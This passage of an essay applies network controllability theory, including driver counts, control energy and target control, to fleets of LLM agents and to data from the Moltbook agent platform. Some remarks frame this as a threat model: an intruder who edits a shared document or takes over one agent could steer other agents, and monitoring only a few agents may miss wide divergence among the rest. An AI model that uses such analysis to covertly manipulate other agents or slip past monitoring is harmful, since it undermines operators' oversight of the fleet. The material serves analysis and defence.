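The coordinator with 100 workers is one of these networks if the workers reply. Suppose the coordinator keeps a separate number for each worker and weighs these numbers differently when it writes to different workers. Each round of replies changes the numbers in a new combination, so a single signal to the coordinator gives full control for almost all strengths, even if all the workers have the same memory. But if the coordinator broadcasts one message that affects all these workers equally, the signal can't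 control the differences between them.

The workers' replies are essential here. If the workers never write back, the coordinator's internal numbers all respond to the signal in fixed proportions, so together they carry no more information about it than one number would. Peruzzo and colleagues prove that extra internal numbers can't make this kind of one-way branching network controllable if the numbers inside an agent don't affect one another.

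### Whether to believe the one-signal result

Zhao and colleagues call the one-signal result "specious" and object to treating the nodes' own dynamics as independent of one another. Liu and Barabási make the same objection in their review. Two of Zhao's colleagues, Liu and Slotine, also wrote the 2011 paper, which already contained the result as a special case. Cowan and colleagues call the conclusion that one signal is enough "neither reasonable nor practical" for real networks, and they take it as a reason to doubt that structural controllability is the right tool for studying them.

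Cowan and colleagues allow that a controller who acts much faster than the nodes' own dynamics may be able to ignore those dynamics. For a fleet, this could mean completing the attempt at control within two or three exchanges, before any agent has forgotten much. Differences in memory would have little time to make the workers diverge, so a count of 99 would be a better guide than a count of one. But they add that the relevant timescale depends on the whole network, and that structural controllability can't represent a slow self-loop because it distinguishes only between zero and non-zero strengths.

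Knowing the exact strengths doesn't remove this problem. In their computations, Yuan and colleagues treat two eigenvalues as identical only if they differ by less than 10^−8. Workers with memory strengths of 0.8 and 0.8000001 would therefore count as different, although no controller could use the difference. Cowan and colleagues think it is more useful to know whether a network is "almost uncontrollable", meaning that some states can be reached only with excessively large signals.

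They also point out that reaching a state is easier than holding it. To keep several weighted sums of the states at chosen constant values, a controller needs at least as many independent signals as there are sums. If 100 workers all have different memories, one signal could in theory bring each worker to its own chosen level of confidence for a moment. After that, the controller could hold only one quantity at a chosen value, such as the workers' average confidence.

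## What counts as a node and a link in a deployment of agents

The counts so far assumed that the interaction network was known. In a real deployment someone has to draw it, and two people using the same logs can draw graphs that need very different numbers of drivers. The choice of graph matters most for full control, because one extra link can change the count.

### Permission, reading and influence

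The easiest graph to draw shows which agents may send messages to which. *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses such a graph, where a link delivers one agent's output to another. But agents often ignore channels open to them. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) lists a shared message pool among the typical ways to organise a team. Any agent may read any message in the pool, so the graph links every agent to every other, and in theory one driver is enough.

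A log of what each agent read gives fewer links than the list of permitted channels, and counting only the messages that changed what an agent did gives fewer still. Removing links can't lower the driver count, because any matching in the smaller graph is also a matching in the larger one. The count for permitted channels is therefore a minimum and may be much too low. It can be too high only if the agents also affect one another through channels missing from the list.

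Influence is the hardest of the three to observe. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, propose a formula that estimates it from the record of messages. They first work out each source's share of the messages an agent receives, giving more weight to recent ones. They then multiply this share by the source's "social power", which is high when other powerful agents read that source. If s_ij is the resulting score of source j for reader i, the influence of j on i is

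C_ij = s_ij^(1/h) / Σ_k s_ik^(1/h)

where the sum runs over all of i's sources and h is the width of the reader's attention. Suppose an agent has three sources with scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. When h is 1, these are also their shares of influence. When h is 0.3, the top source's share rises to 81 per cent, and when h is 3, it falls to 39 per cent.

Narrow attention can greatly raise the driver count. Suppose 24 agents without memory all read one another, so that one driver is enough. If each agent takes in only its top source, and one prominent agent is the top source for all the others, a maximum matching has two links, one out of the prominent agent and one into it. Full control then takes 22 drivers. But under the formula, every source an agent has read has some influence on it, so the count rises to 22 only if someone chooses to leave out the weak links.

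In their experiments, Liu, Zhang and colleagues made that decision with a cutoff, showing each agent only the sources that made up 90 per cent of its influence. In one test, 24 agents each held a different clue to a problem, and a confident agent with the wrong answer was in the most prominent position. Widening attention raised the group's accuracy by 64 percentage points. In Werewolf, a game in which 16 players try to unmask a hidden adversary, the gain was 61 points.

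These results concern the accuracy of a group's judgement, not full control. They also don't measure how agents left to themselves divide their attention, because the researchers imposed the formula by choosing what each agent saw. In a separate test where agents estimated a number, narrow attention increased the group's error only when the formula favoured prominent sources. With social power switched off, the error at narrow attention fell from about 42 to 5.5. In tests where the researchers told agents to hold on to their own initial information, the formula predicted the groups' estimates fairly well, accounting for about three-quarters of the variation.

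Another approach is to remove links and observe the effect. *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* looks for a smaller graph on which the team performs its task as before. But a link that makes no difference to the final answer may still change an agent's state, so this graph could be too sparse for a full-control calculation. A link's strength also depends on the rest of the network. The survey *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes experiments in which dense networks increased the influence of both helpful and harmful information. Influence also depends on how a message is worded, which a fixed graph leaves out.

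### Four graphs of Moltbook

These choices greatly change the graph of Moltbook, the social platform for agents. In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) collected 20,040 posts and 192,410 comments from its first twelve days and built two graphs. One joins agents who posted in the same community, and has 10,191 agents and about 32 million links. The other has a link from each commenter to the author of the post, and has 14,067 agents but only 109,032 links.

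A comment is evidence that the commenter read the post, so influence through reading runs from author to commenter, against the direction of the links in the comment graph. If authors also read the comments they receive, influence runs both ways. The table shows how many agents a controller would have to act on directly for full control in each case. Every agent is assumed to have a memory of a different strength, so the controller must act on one agent in each group that receives no link from outside. The figures follow from the numbers of agents and separate components that Price and colleagues report.

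| A affects B if | Agents in the graph | Agents to touch |
|---|---|---|
| B commented on A's post | 14,067 | at least 5,144 |
| A commented on B's post | 14,067 | at least 3,876 |
| either commented on the other's post | 14,067 | 9 |
| both posted in the same community | 10,191 | 215 |

The figure of 5,144 comes from agents who posted but never commented, and so received no links. The figure of 9 depends on influence running both ways along every link, which is unlikely here. Only about 1 per cent of the links in the comment graph had a link in the opposite direction. Many post authors had probably left before the comments arrived, since the median account was active for 2.48 minutes.

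Gaps in the data affect every row except the last. The platform supplied at most 100 comments per post and no replies to comments, and an agent that read a post without commenting left no record. Some of the 5,144 agents may therefore have been influenced in ways the graph doesn't show.

Other researchers drew the links differently. Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, linked each reply to the comment it answered, or to the post if it answered no comment. Their network had 17,417 agents and 161,320 links by 2 February, six days before Price and colleagues stopped collecting data. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) covers the first three and a half days and reports that about 20 per cent of links were reciprocated, whereas Price and colleagues found 1 per cent. This difference could change a driver count considerably,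 because two agents that write to each other form a loop, and a matching can cover both so that neither has to be a driver.

It is also unclear which accounts should be nodes. Almost half of the accounts that Price and colleagues studied posted or commented exactly once. An account that never returns has no next state to control, and leaving such accounts out would shrink the graph and change every row of the table. They also could not tell agents' accounts from people's.

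### Agents with several state variables

A node may also need more than one number. Suppose a planner has separate levels of confidence in a design and in a schedule, and a worker has a single number. The planner's confidence in the design affects both its confidence in the schedule and the worker's number, and there are no other links. Controlling all three numbers takes two signals. One must enter the planner's confidence in the design. The other can enter its confidence in the schedule, so that the controller acts only on the planner, or it can enter the worker's number, so that the controller acts on both agents.

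An ordinary matching might return either answer, because it minimises the number of variables rather than agents. *Controllability of Networks with Multivariable Agents* (Ouyang, Pati and colleagues, 2018) minimises the number of agents by turning the problem into a linear program whose variables are all 0 or 1. An operator has to get access to each agent but can then change several things in its prompt at once, so the number of agents is the more useful count.

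The graph can stay manageable even if each agent is described by thousands of numbers. In *Scalable controllability analysis of structured networks*, Jia, Shali and colleagues (2020) study the stricter kind of control that must hold for every set of non-zero strengths. They prove that a test for this control can replace each node with one that has only one or two variables, however many the original had. Extra variables can't make up for a missing connection, though. Peruzzo and colleagues prove that their method of restoring control by adding internal variables fails if any agent can't be reached by a signal.

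### Group chats

In a group chat, one message reaches several agents at once, and an agent may respond to a combination of messages that would have had no effect separately. A hypergraph can represent both, because its links can join more than two nodes. *Structural Controllability of Large-Scale Hypergraphs* (Pickard, Mao and Chen, 2026) extends Lin's two conditions to hypergraphs. In the paper's model, a link changes its receivers' states at a rate that depends on the product of its senders' states.

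A product is zero if any factor is zero, so a signal can pass through a group link only after it has reached every sender. Suppose the reviewer in the team of five reacts to the product of the three workers' states, and so does nothing while any worker is undecided. Suppose also that every agent starts undecided and the controller signals only the first two workers, which is enough in the linear theory. The reviewer then waits for worker 3, worker 3 waits for the planner, and the planner waits for the reviewer. These three agents therefore stay undecided, so full control takes at least three drivers.

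Lin's other condition rules out dilations, which are groups with more members than independent influences on them. If two workers receive all their messages through the same group chat, Pickard and colleagues count them as a dilation, because whatever reaches one worker also reaches the other. This holds however many agents write in the chat. Modelling the chat as separate links from each writer to each worker would remove the dilation, since the linear theory lets every reader weigh every writer differently. The group version suits workers that are identical copies, but if they read the same chat in different ways, the linear version is more suitable.

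The extended rule can give the wrong result if someone draws one message to two workers as two links. The links then count as two independent influences, although both carry the same signal and the controller can't set the workers separately.

Matching also becomes a poor guide to the number of drivers. Pickard and colleagues generated random hypergraphs with 20 nodes and 20 group links of six nodes each. Matching alone gave an average of 2.8 drivers, but an exhaustive search found that full control needed 8.8. Their fast method, which starts with a matching and then adds nodes until signals can reach the whole network, used 11.8.

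The result on full control covers only products of an odd number of states, because some products of an even number can't change sign. For example, if a worker's state changes at a rate equal to the square of the planner's state, no signal to the planner can lower the worker's state.

Group links are common in practice. Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies*, represented each Moltbook thread within an hour as one group link between the author and everyone who commented. This gave 49,519 group links among 23,840 agents. The links joined about ten agents on average, and 97 per cent joined three or more. But most of these groups consisted of a prominent agent and commenters who didn't interact with one another. Such a thread is probably better described as a single message from the author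 to many readers than as a ten-way conversation. The links also have no direction, so one would have to separate senders from receivers before calculating the drivers.

### Different messages to different agents

An agent can tell different recipients different things. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (Nepusz and Vicsek, 2011) gives each link a state, which could stand for what one agent is currently telling another. Each agent turns its incoming messages into outgoing ones and can combine them differently for each recipient. Full control in this model means being able to produce any combination of messages, rather than any combination of beliefs. A controller who takes over an agent can set all of its outgoing messages.

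The smallest set of drivers then consists of every agent with more outgoing than incoming links, plus one agent from each connected component in which every agent has equal numbers of both. The table compares this rule with the matching calculation for agents without memory.

| Fleet | Drivers, one state per agent | Drivers, one state per link |
|---|---|---|
| Team of five | 2 (any two workers) | 1 (the planner) |
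| Coordinator and 100 workers, writing both ways | 99 | 1 |
| Coordinator that only gives orders to 100 workers | 100 | 1 |
| 100 workers that only report to a coordinator | 100 | 100 |

The planner is now the only driver the team needs, although it never belonged to a smallest driver set when each agent had one state. Controlling the team still takes two independent signals, but both can enter through the planner because the controller can tell different workers different things.

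Real networks show equally large reversals. In a record of messages between Wikipedia users, Nepusz and Vicsek found that the driver share was 97 per cent with states on nodes and 2 per cent with states on links. In the manufacturing company, the matching calculation gave one driver out of 77 people, while the link version gave 60 per cent of them. The matching calculation gave so few drivers in the organisational networks because between 75 and 80 per cent of the connections in each were reciprocated.

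The link version suits a coordinator that writes a separate brief for each worker, but not Moltbook posts, because every reader of a post sees the same text.

### Links that appear and disappear

Some teams of agents change their links while they work. In *Learning Who Talks to Whom* (2026), each agent may broadcast to the others, write only to partners with high scores, or stay silent, and these choices set the links for the next round.

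Links that change over time can make control easier. *The fundamental advantages of temporal networks* (Li, Cornelius and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with one node that affects two others. A signal to the first node can set the other two independently if the links are active at different times, but not if both are always active. A planner could set worker 1 while only that link is active, then set worker 2 while only the other link is active. This works only if worker 1 remembers its setting between rounds.

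Li and colleagues also studied records of face-to-face conversations at a conference, divided into periods of about 17 minutes. When they kept the periods in order, the network became fully controllable after 71 of them, or about 20 hours. When they merged the periods into one fixed network, full control took 185 periods, or more than two days.

Merging can also create paths that never existed. If B writes to C on Monday and A writes to B on Tuesday, A's message can't have reached C through B, although the merged graph shows a path from A to C. *Phase transition in the controllability of temporal networks* (2013) therefore bases control on paths whose links occur in the right order. *Higher-order models capture changes in controllability of temporal networks* (2017) shows that changing the order of the same links can change how much of the network is controllable. This is a serious problem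 for Moltbook because the comment graph merges twelve days of activity, while 59 per cent of accounts were active for less than an hour.

Li and colleagues assume that the controller can't affect when links appear. In a team that chooses its links according to what its agents are doing, a signal may also change who talks to whom next, so no fixed sequence of graphs describes the team.

### Shared documents and other common sources

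Agents also affect one another through things they all read. Suppose the three workers in the team of five consult a shared document, and we count the document as a sixth node whose state is the confidence expressed in it. If the agents have no memory, the document can supply one worker and the planner can supply another, but the result depends on who writes the document.

| Who writes the document | Drivers | Smallest sets |
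|---|---|---|
| No document | 2 | any two workers |
| Nobody in the team | 2 | the document and any one worker |
| The reviewer | 2 | any one worker, with either the document or the planner |
| Worker 3 | 1 | any one worker |

If no agent on the team writes the document, the controller has to edit it directly, but needs to reach only one worker instead of two. That could help an intruder who finds a web page easier to alter than an agent. If worker 3 writes the document, a signal to worker 3 reaches worker 2 through the document after two steps and worker 1 through the reviewer and the planner after three. Because these delays differ, one signal can replace two. The number of drivers stays the same in every case if the document keeps some of its content from step to step.

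An operator may prefer to keep messages and shared files as separate graphs of the same agents, for instance to control the fleet through either channel alone. Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Optimized Control of Duplex Networks*, show that choosing a smallest driver set for each graph separately can require access to more nodes than necessary. In their example, the drivers are nodes 1 and 2 in one graph and nodes 4 and 5 in the other. Nodes 3 and 4 would work for both graphs, which reduces the total from four drivers to two. Their algorithm maximizes the overlap between the two driver sets without adding drivers to either.

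A common system prompt, the standing instructions that every agent receives, is also a source with many readers. Adding one to the coordinator and its 100 workers makes little difference to full control. The count remains 99, with the prompt replacing just one of the workers, because every agent receives the same instructions. If the controller only wants to shift the workers' average, editing the prompt may be enough.

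A shared base model sends no messages while the fleet runs, so it is not a node in the graph. It makes the agents respond alike, and that effect belongs in the strengths of the links and self-loops. Replacing the model changes the agents' update rules.

A shared source is easy to mistake for influence between agents. If two agents read the same page and then write the same thing, a graph based on similar behaviour will link them even if neither has seen the other's message. This error is easy to make on Moltbook. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* reports that 34 per cent of messages were exact copies of widely used templates, and Price and colleagues found one title 413 times. Lu and colleagues found at least one sign of coordination (unusual traffic, bursts of activity, duplicated content or synchronised posting) in 66 per cent of agents. These signs don't prove that the accounts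 shared an operator, but if they did, that operator could send signals to many nodes at once through links that a graph of public comments wouldn't show.

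## How far and at what cost a few agents can push the rest

The driver counts so far show only whether full control is possible when signals can be arbitrarily large. But a controlled agent can only send messages, and each message can influence its reader only by a limited amount.

### A chain of six agents

Suppose six agents without memory stand in a line, and each writes only to the next. Each link passes on 0.3 of a change. By the matching calculation, full control needs only one driver, the first agent. But a one-unit change in the first agent changes the last by 0.3^5 = 0.00243 units, so moving the last agent by one unit takes an input of about 412 units.

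If the states are log-odds, an input of 412 would make the first agent certain to within about 10^−179. If inputs are instead limited to between −5 and 5, an undecided agent can reach at most 99.3 per cent confidence. The last column of the table shows how far the controller can then move each agent from 50 per cent.

| Agent | Change per unit of input | Input that moves it by one unit | Highest confidence with inputs up to 5 |
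|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 99.3% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 81.8% |
| 3 | 0.09 | 11.1 | 61.1% |
| 4 | 0.027 | 37 | 53.4% |
| 5 | 0.0081 | 123 | 51.0% |
| 6 | 0.00243 | 412 | 50.3% |

Extra time doesn't help here, because agents without memory can't accumulate the effect of repeated messages.

### The Gramian and control energy

Control theorists usually measure how hard it is to reach a state by the control energy, the sum of the squares of all the inputs. Liu and Barabási explain that in some electrical circuits this sum is proportional to the energy lost, while in social systems it is a looser measure of effort.

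The minimum energy comes from a matrix called the controllability Gramian. Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo (2013), in *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks*, give its step-by-step form:

W = BBᵀ + A BBᵀ Aᵀ + A² BBᵀ (Aᵀ)² + ...

The sum has one term for each step the controller may use, and ᵀ means swapping a matrix's rows and columns. With N steps, W is Kalman's matrix K multiplied by Kᵀ. Taking the network from zero to a state x then costs at least

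xᵀ W⁻¹ x

Each eigenvalue μ of W corresponds to a pattern of states, and moving the network one unit along that pattern takes control energy 1/μ. A network passes Kalman's test if none of these eigenvalues is zero, but if one is very close to zero, the energy needed may be extremely large.

In the chain, each pattern involves a single agent. The control energies, which are the squares of the inputs in the table, are 1, 11, 123, 1,372, 15,242 and 169,351. The average for a randomly chosen state one unit from zero is also high, at about 31,000. Pasqualetti and colleagues analyse the same kind of chain with links of strength 0.5, where each added agent multiplies the highest control energy by four.

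Engineers rarely use the minimum-energy signals. Liu and Barabási note that these signals follow a plan fixed in advance, which makes them very sensitive to noise. An operator would do better to read the agents' replies and adjust the signals in response. This makes control more reliable, but it still takes at least the minimum energy, as every strategy does.

The minimum energy also gives a quick test for bounded inputs. If no input can exceed U, then m drivers can supply at most m · T · U² of energy in T steps, so they can't reach any state that requires more. Even a state that requires less may be out of reach, because it may need a single input larger than U.

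### How the cost grows as drivers become fewer

*Spectrum of Controlling and Observing Complex Networks* (Yan, Tsekenis and colleagues, 2015) calculates how the maximum control energy depends on the number of drivers in stable networks where influence is equal in both directions along each link. In a network of N nodes with N_D drivers, the maximum grows roughly as e^(N/N_D), which is e^N for a single driver. When the controller drives every node of a typical network with hubs, it grows more slowly than N. For 100 agents, e^(N/N_D) is about 3 × 10^43 with one driver, 22,000 with ten and 7 with fifty. These figures leave out constants, so they indicate only the scale.

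Some patterns have low costs. With one driver, the costs are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, as in the chain, and they spanned more than a hundred orders of magnitude in the real networks that Yan and colleagues tested. With more drivers, the costs form bands. About N_D patterns, where N_D is the number of drivers, have low costs, the next N_D cost many times more, and so on. If the controller of the six-agent chain also drives the fourth agent, the costs become roughly 1, 11 and 123, each occurring twice, so the highest falls from 169,351 to about 123.

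*The paradox of controlling complex networks* (2015) also recommends placing extra drivers along the long chains that signals have to travel, which reduces the energy needed for control. It reports that this energy rises exponentially with the length of the longest chain, and that most of the real networks it tested needed enormous energy even though they were structurally controllable.

Pasqualetti and colleagues prove a lower limit for stable networks with equal influence in both directions. With m drivers, the hardest state at a distance of one unit costs at least

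(1 − λ²) / λ^(2(⌈N/m⌉ − 1))

Here λ is the fraction of the slowest-fading pattern that survives each step, and ⌈N/m⌉ is N/m rounded up. For 100 agents with λ = 0.9, the limit is about 218 million with one driver and 1.3 with ten. Therefore, if the controller can use only a fixed amount of effort, the number of drivers has to grow in proportion to the network.

Fleets made of loosely connected teams may be easier to control. In Pasqualetti and colleagues' method, the controller drives every agent that links one team to another, plus any others needed to control each team separately. Its signals cancel the influence of other teams, so it can steer each team independently. If link strengths and the number of links per agent stay bounded, the control effort doesn't rise with the number of teams. *Prevalence and scalable control of localized networks* (2022) also uses local structure to decide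 where to place drivers in large networks.

Driving a hub can take a lot of energy. Yan, Ren and colleagues (2012), in *Controlling complex networks*, found that driving a node with more links didn't generally lower the maximum energy needed. A hub affects many nodes in similar ways, and similar nodes are hard to move to different states. The coordinator with two nearly identical workers had this problem and needed inputs of 100 and −79 to separate their states.

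A small group of driver agents is also a poor place from which to monitor the rest. Yan and colleagues showed in their 2015 paper that the patterns hardest to set from a group of nodes are also the hardest to detect from that group. An operator who watches only a few agents could therefore miss large differences among the others.

### When a computer cannot find the signals

Sun and Motter (2013), in *Controllability transition and nonlocality in network control*, tested whether a computer could calculate the control signals that should exist in theory. They generated random networks in which every node had a self-loop of random strength, so one driver was enough to pass Kalman's test. They computed the minimum-energy signals with ordinary 16-digit arithmetic and counted a run as a success if the network ended within a millionth of a unit of its target.

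The calculation always failed with few drivers. The success rate jumped from nearly zero to nearly one when the controller drove about 20 per cent of the nodes, and the jump was sharper in larger networks. Choosing the nodes with the most or fewest links instead of random ones made little difference.

The failures come from rounding. To find the signals, the computer must invert the Gramian, and tiny eigenvalues turn small rounding errors into large ones. Computing with more digits helps only a little, because removing drivers shrinks the smallest eigenvalue exponentially. For a fleet of agents, the required share of drivers is probably higher than 20 per cent, since nobody can word a message precisely enough to control its effect to even three digits.

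Sun and Motter also measured the path the network takes to its target. In networks of 100 nodes with 15 drivers, reaching a state only 0.01 units away took a path about 100,000 units long on average. A node without its own signal moves only as its neighbours push it, so to lower that node's state slightly, the controller may first have to push the neighbours far in the opposite direction. Agents may act on the beliefs they hold along the way. A worker that has to become convinced a patch is broken before it can settle on mild approval might delete the patch in the meantime.

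### Agreement costs less than separate settings

The chain looks very different if the goal is to bring every agent to the same position. Suppose each agent after the first keeps 0.7 of its own state and takes 0.3 from the agent before it:

x_i(t+1) = 0.7 · x_i(t) + 0.3 · x_(i−1)(t)

The links are as weak as before, but each agent now moves towards the one it reads. If all the agents start at 0 and the controller holds the first agent at 1, the last agent passes 0.5 after 16 steps, 0.9 after 25 and 0.99 after 35. The controller never needs a value above 1, because each agent's memory accumulates the effect of repeated messages.

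The same happens in any network where agents average what they read with their own state, as long as the fixed agent can reach all the others and none of them is stubborn (keeps giving weight to its initial view). A similar result holds when the controller adds a signal to one agent instead of holding it fixed. Yan and colleagues showed in 2012 that, for networks on the border between stable and unstable, the energy needed to bring every node to zero falls in proportion to 1/T, where T is the time available. These networks include averaging networks with equal influence in both directions. Averaging works the same way around any value, so the result also applies to moving the agents to any shared position.

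Setting each agent's state separately is much harder. Suppose the controller has to bring the last agent in the averaging chain to 1 and the four agents between it and the first to 0. The fastest way takes five steps, and the first agent's state has to be 412, −1,152, 1,210, −565 and 99 in turn. Taking more steps reduces these values, but their squares must still add up to at least 395. Each agent added to the chain multiplies this minimum by 2.89, so with 20 agents after the first it is about 3 billion.

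### Steering only part of the fleet

Between these two goals lies target control, which sets only a chosen subset of the states. If C picks out these targets, the test is like Kalman's:

rank [CB, CAB, ..., CA^(N−1)B] = number of targets

*Target control of complex networks* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2014) gives a rule for networks without loops. One driver can control a set of targets if its path to each target has a different length. The controller can then time its messages so that each target receives the right one at the same moment. In the six-agent chain, every agent is at a different distance from the first, so the first can control all the others. A coordinator's workers are all one step away, so a signal to the coordinator can set only one of them independently.

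When one driver may not be enough, Gao and colleagues work backwards from the targets. A program matches as many targets as possible to nodes that send to them, and makes the unmatched targets drivers. The matched senders become the next targets, and the program repeats this until it has no new nodes to match. The resulting drivers can always control the original targets, but a smaller set may exist. *Efficient target control of complex networks based on preferential matching* (Zhang, Wang and Lv, 2016) shows a small network where this method gives one, two or three drivers for the same four targets, depending on which maximum matchings the program finds. The paper's own version often gives fewer drivers by favouring nodes that it has already chosen.

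Controlling only part of a network takes fewer drivers, but the size of the reduction varies widely. In the coordinator's fleet without memory, controlling 50 of the 100 workers takes 49 drivers instead of 99, so the number of drivers falls roughly in proportion to the number of targets. The same was true in the gene networks that Gao and colleagues studied, while in metabolic networks the number of drivers fell faster. In some networks it fell more slowly. Zhang and colleagues needed 40 per cent of all nodes as drivers to control a random half of the Wikipedia voting network, compared with 67 per cent to control all of it.

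Using fewer drivers can also require stronger signals. Gao and colleagues simulated a seven-node network that needs three drivers for full control but only one to control a particular set of five target nodes. The three signals stayed in single digits while bringing all seven nodes from 0 to 10, but the single signal had to reach into the hundreds to bring just the five targets to 10. An intruder with access to one agent could not send such a signal if that agent's messages have limited effect.

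Target control saves energy when the drivers stay the same and the controller reduces the number of targets. Klickstein, Shirin and Sorrentino (2016), in *Energy Scaling of Targeted Optimal Control of Complex Networks*, give an example with three nodes, where setting all three cost 382 and setting just one cost 66.3. In larger networks with about half the nodes driven, the highest cost fell exponentially as they removed targets at random:

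log(highest cost) ≈ constant + η · (share of nodes targeted)

η depends on the network. If η were 20, targeting half the nodes instead of all of them would divide the maximum control energy by about 22,000. Klickstein and colleagues found the largest reductions in sparse networks with hubs, which also take the most energy to control fully.

These are averages over many sets of targets, but the cost also depends on which agents are the targets, as *Controlling network dynamics* (2020) points out. In the six-agent chain without memory, a controller who only needs to steer the first three agents reduces the highest cost from 169,351 to 123. One who only needs to steer the last agent still needs an input of 412. In many teams the last agent matters most because it delivers the output.

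### What one driver can do with bounded messages

Full control from one driver looks much less useful once inputs are bounded. In the network of 100 agents with λ = 0.9, full control takes at least 100 steps, because each step adds only one independent direction. If the only driver can't receive an input larger than 5, the controller can supply at most 100 × 5² = 2,500 units of control energy (the sum of squared inputs) in 100 steps. Reaching the hardest state one unit away takes at least 218 million, so the controller can move the fleet no more than 0.0034 units in that direction. Even if the whole change fell on one undecided agent, its confidence would shift by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Moving the fleet the full unit would take at least 8.7 million steps.

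With ten drivers, the controller could use up to 25,000 units of energy in 100 steps, and the lower limit on the energy needed for full control is only 1.3. The energy test therefore no longer rules out full control, but it may still be infeasible because the energy actually needed may be far above that limit.

Bounded inputs also make the dispute over memory less important in practice. *Networkcontrology* (2015) observes that, in numerical calculations, control generally requires many inputs, whether the theory gives one driver or several. An operator who finds that a fleet needs only one driver should estimate the link strengths and calculate the Gramian before relying on that result.

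One driver may still be enough for a less demanding goal. According to the results of Yan and colleagues, a single driver can typically move about one pattern with little effort. In a fleet whose agents average their positions, this is the pattern in which all the agents move together, so someone who controls one agent has a realistic chance of choosing the position on which the fleet agrees.

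## Where the linear result fails for agents that are not linear

The driver counts and control energies so far are for agents that respond in proportion to what they receive. A language model's response can also level off, jump or depend on chance. Control theorists often linearise such systems, replacing a curved update rule with the straight-line rule that fits it best around one state. For full control, this is reliable close to a state of rest. Further away, linearisation can make a network look controllable when it is not, or the reverse.

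### What linearisation guarantees

Linearising a fleet would mean changing one agent's state slightly and measuring how much each reader's next state changes. The ratio of the second change to the first is the link strength in A, and the same measurements for outside signals give B.

An equilibrium is a state in which the network stays while the signals are constant. If the network linearised around an equilibrium passes Kalman's test, the controller can take the real network from that equilibrium to any state in some region around it. Liu and Barabási add that this works even with very small signals, and that a similar guarantee holds along a path the network is already following. Their example is a stick balanced on a palm. The linearised equations are controllable at the upright equilibrium, and people can balance sticks, but these equations don't help once the stick has fallen over.

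The guarantee doesn't give the size of the region, which may be tiny. Also, a network that fails the linear test may still be controllable.

### A node that can only rise

In 2011, Wang and colleagues tried to extend linearisation to long journeys by steering a network through a chain of nearby states and linearising again at each one. They concluded that one driver could fully control any network whose links all run both ways, if each node has a single state. Sun, Cornelius and colleagues (2011), in *Comment on "Controllability of Complex Networks with Nonlinear Dynamics"*, replied with a counterexample that has only two nodes:

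dx1/dt = 2x1² + a12 · (x2² − x1²) + u

dx2/dt = x2² + a21 · (x1² − x2²)

The controller sends a signal u to node 1 only. If a21 is 0.5, the second equation becomes dx2/dt = 0.5x1² + 0.5x2², which is never negative, so no signal can lower x2. The same is true for every a21 between 0 and 1. But the linearised network has a link from node 1 to node 2 with strength 2 · a21 · x1. This strength is non-zero whenever x1 is non-zero, so the linear theory predicts that a signal to node 1 controls both nodes.

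The example doesn't contradict the guarantee, because node 2 is at rest only when both states are zero, and the linearised link disappears there too. Wang and colleagues went wrong by relying on linearisation at states where the network was still moving.

A fleet could behave this way if the states were levels of alarm and one agent became more alarmed whenever the other expressed a strong view, whether for or against. The controller could raise that agent's alarm but never lower it.

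Sending the signal to both nodes doesn't always help. With a12 = 0.7 and a21 = 0.5, a single signal that enters both nodes equally cancels out of the difference x2 − x1, so that difference can only fall. The linear theory often allows one signal to serve several agents, so a controller who relied on the theory could reach every agent and still lack full control.

### Why small changes need long detours

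Sun and colleagues traced the error to the long detours that linear networks often take to nearby states, which Sun and Motter later measured. Two nodes are enough to show the cause:

dx1/dt = x1 + u

dx2/dt = x1

Suppose x1 is 1 and the controller must lower x2 by 0.001, then return x1 to 1. Since x2 falls only while x1 is negative, the controller has to move x1 from 1 to below 0 and back. This detour is over a thousand times as large as the change in x2, and x1 would still have to fall below 0 for any smaller change.

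The proof extends this to any linear network with a node that receives no signal. That node's rate of change is a weighted sum of the network's states. If the sum is positive, the node's value keeps rising until the network crosses into the region where the sum is negative. The distance to that region depends on the starting state, not on how small the intended change is. Almost every state has this problem, but an equilibrium doesn't because the sum is zero there and the controller can make it slightly positive or negative.

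In a truly linear network, a detour only uses more energy. If the linear equations are accurate only near the starting state, the detour takes the network to states where they no longer apply. Acting quickly makes this worse. Suppose the link strengths into an undriven node add up to S, and the controller has to bring that node to zero from a distance d within time T. Sun and colleagues prove that the network must at some point be at least d/(S · T) from zero. With S = 1, d = 0.1 and T = 0.01, that distance is at least 10.

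They prefer attractor control because holding a network in a state that isn't stable generally requires direct control of every node. Attractor control only has to push the network until it will settle into a desired stable state by itself.

### How a car parks

A system can also fail Kalman's test and still be controllable. Liu and Barabási give the example of a car, described by its two position coordinates, its heading and the angle of its front wheels. The driver has two inputs, steering and driving. Under the linearised equations for a car at rest with its wheels straight, the driver can move forwards or backwards and turn the wheels, but cannot change the car's heading or move it sideways. The car therefore fails the test, even though drivers can do both by manoeuvring back and forth, as they do when parking in a tight space.

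A car's two inputs, steering and driving, can move it sideways when they are combined in a particular order. Steering, driving, steering back and reversing leaves the car slightly displaced and turned, which Liu and Barabási call a "wriggle". Combining wriggles with driving in the same way produces the sideways movement, called a "slide".

A Lie bracket calculates the result of such a sequence. If f and g are the directions in which two inputs move the state x, their bracket is

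[f, g] = (∂g/∂x) f − (∂f/∂x) g

When the controller applies f, g, the reverse of f and the reverse of g for a short time τ each, the network moves by about τ² [f, g]. If each step is ten times shorter, the network moves about a hundred times less. This is why parking in a tight space takes so many turns of the wheel.

A fleet could have similar hidden directions. Suppose a controller sends signals u1 and u2 to two agents, whose states x1 and x2 change at those rates, and a third agent's state changes at the rate u2 · x1 − u1 · x2. All three states start at 0, where the linearised network has no link to the third agent. The controller raises x1 by 1, raises x2 by 1, then returns x1 to 0 and finally x2. The third agent's state is now 2. If the first two agents' roles had been swapped, it would be −2. An agent whose conclusion depends on the order in which it hears two arguments might be open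 to this kind of steering.

### Being able to move in every direction

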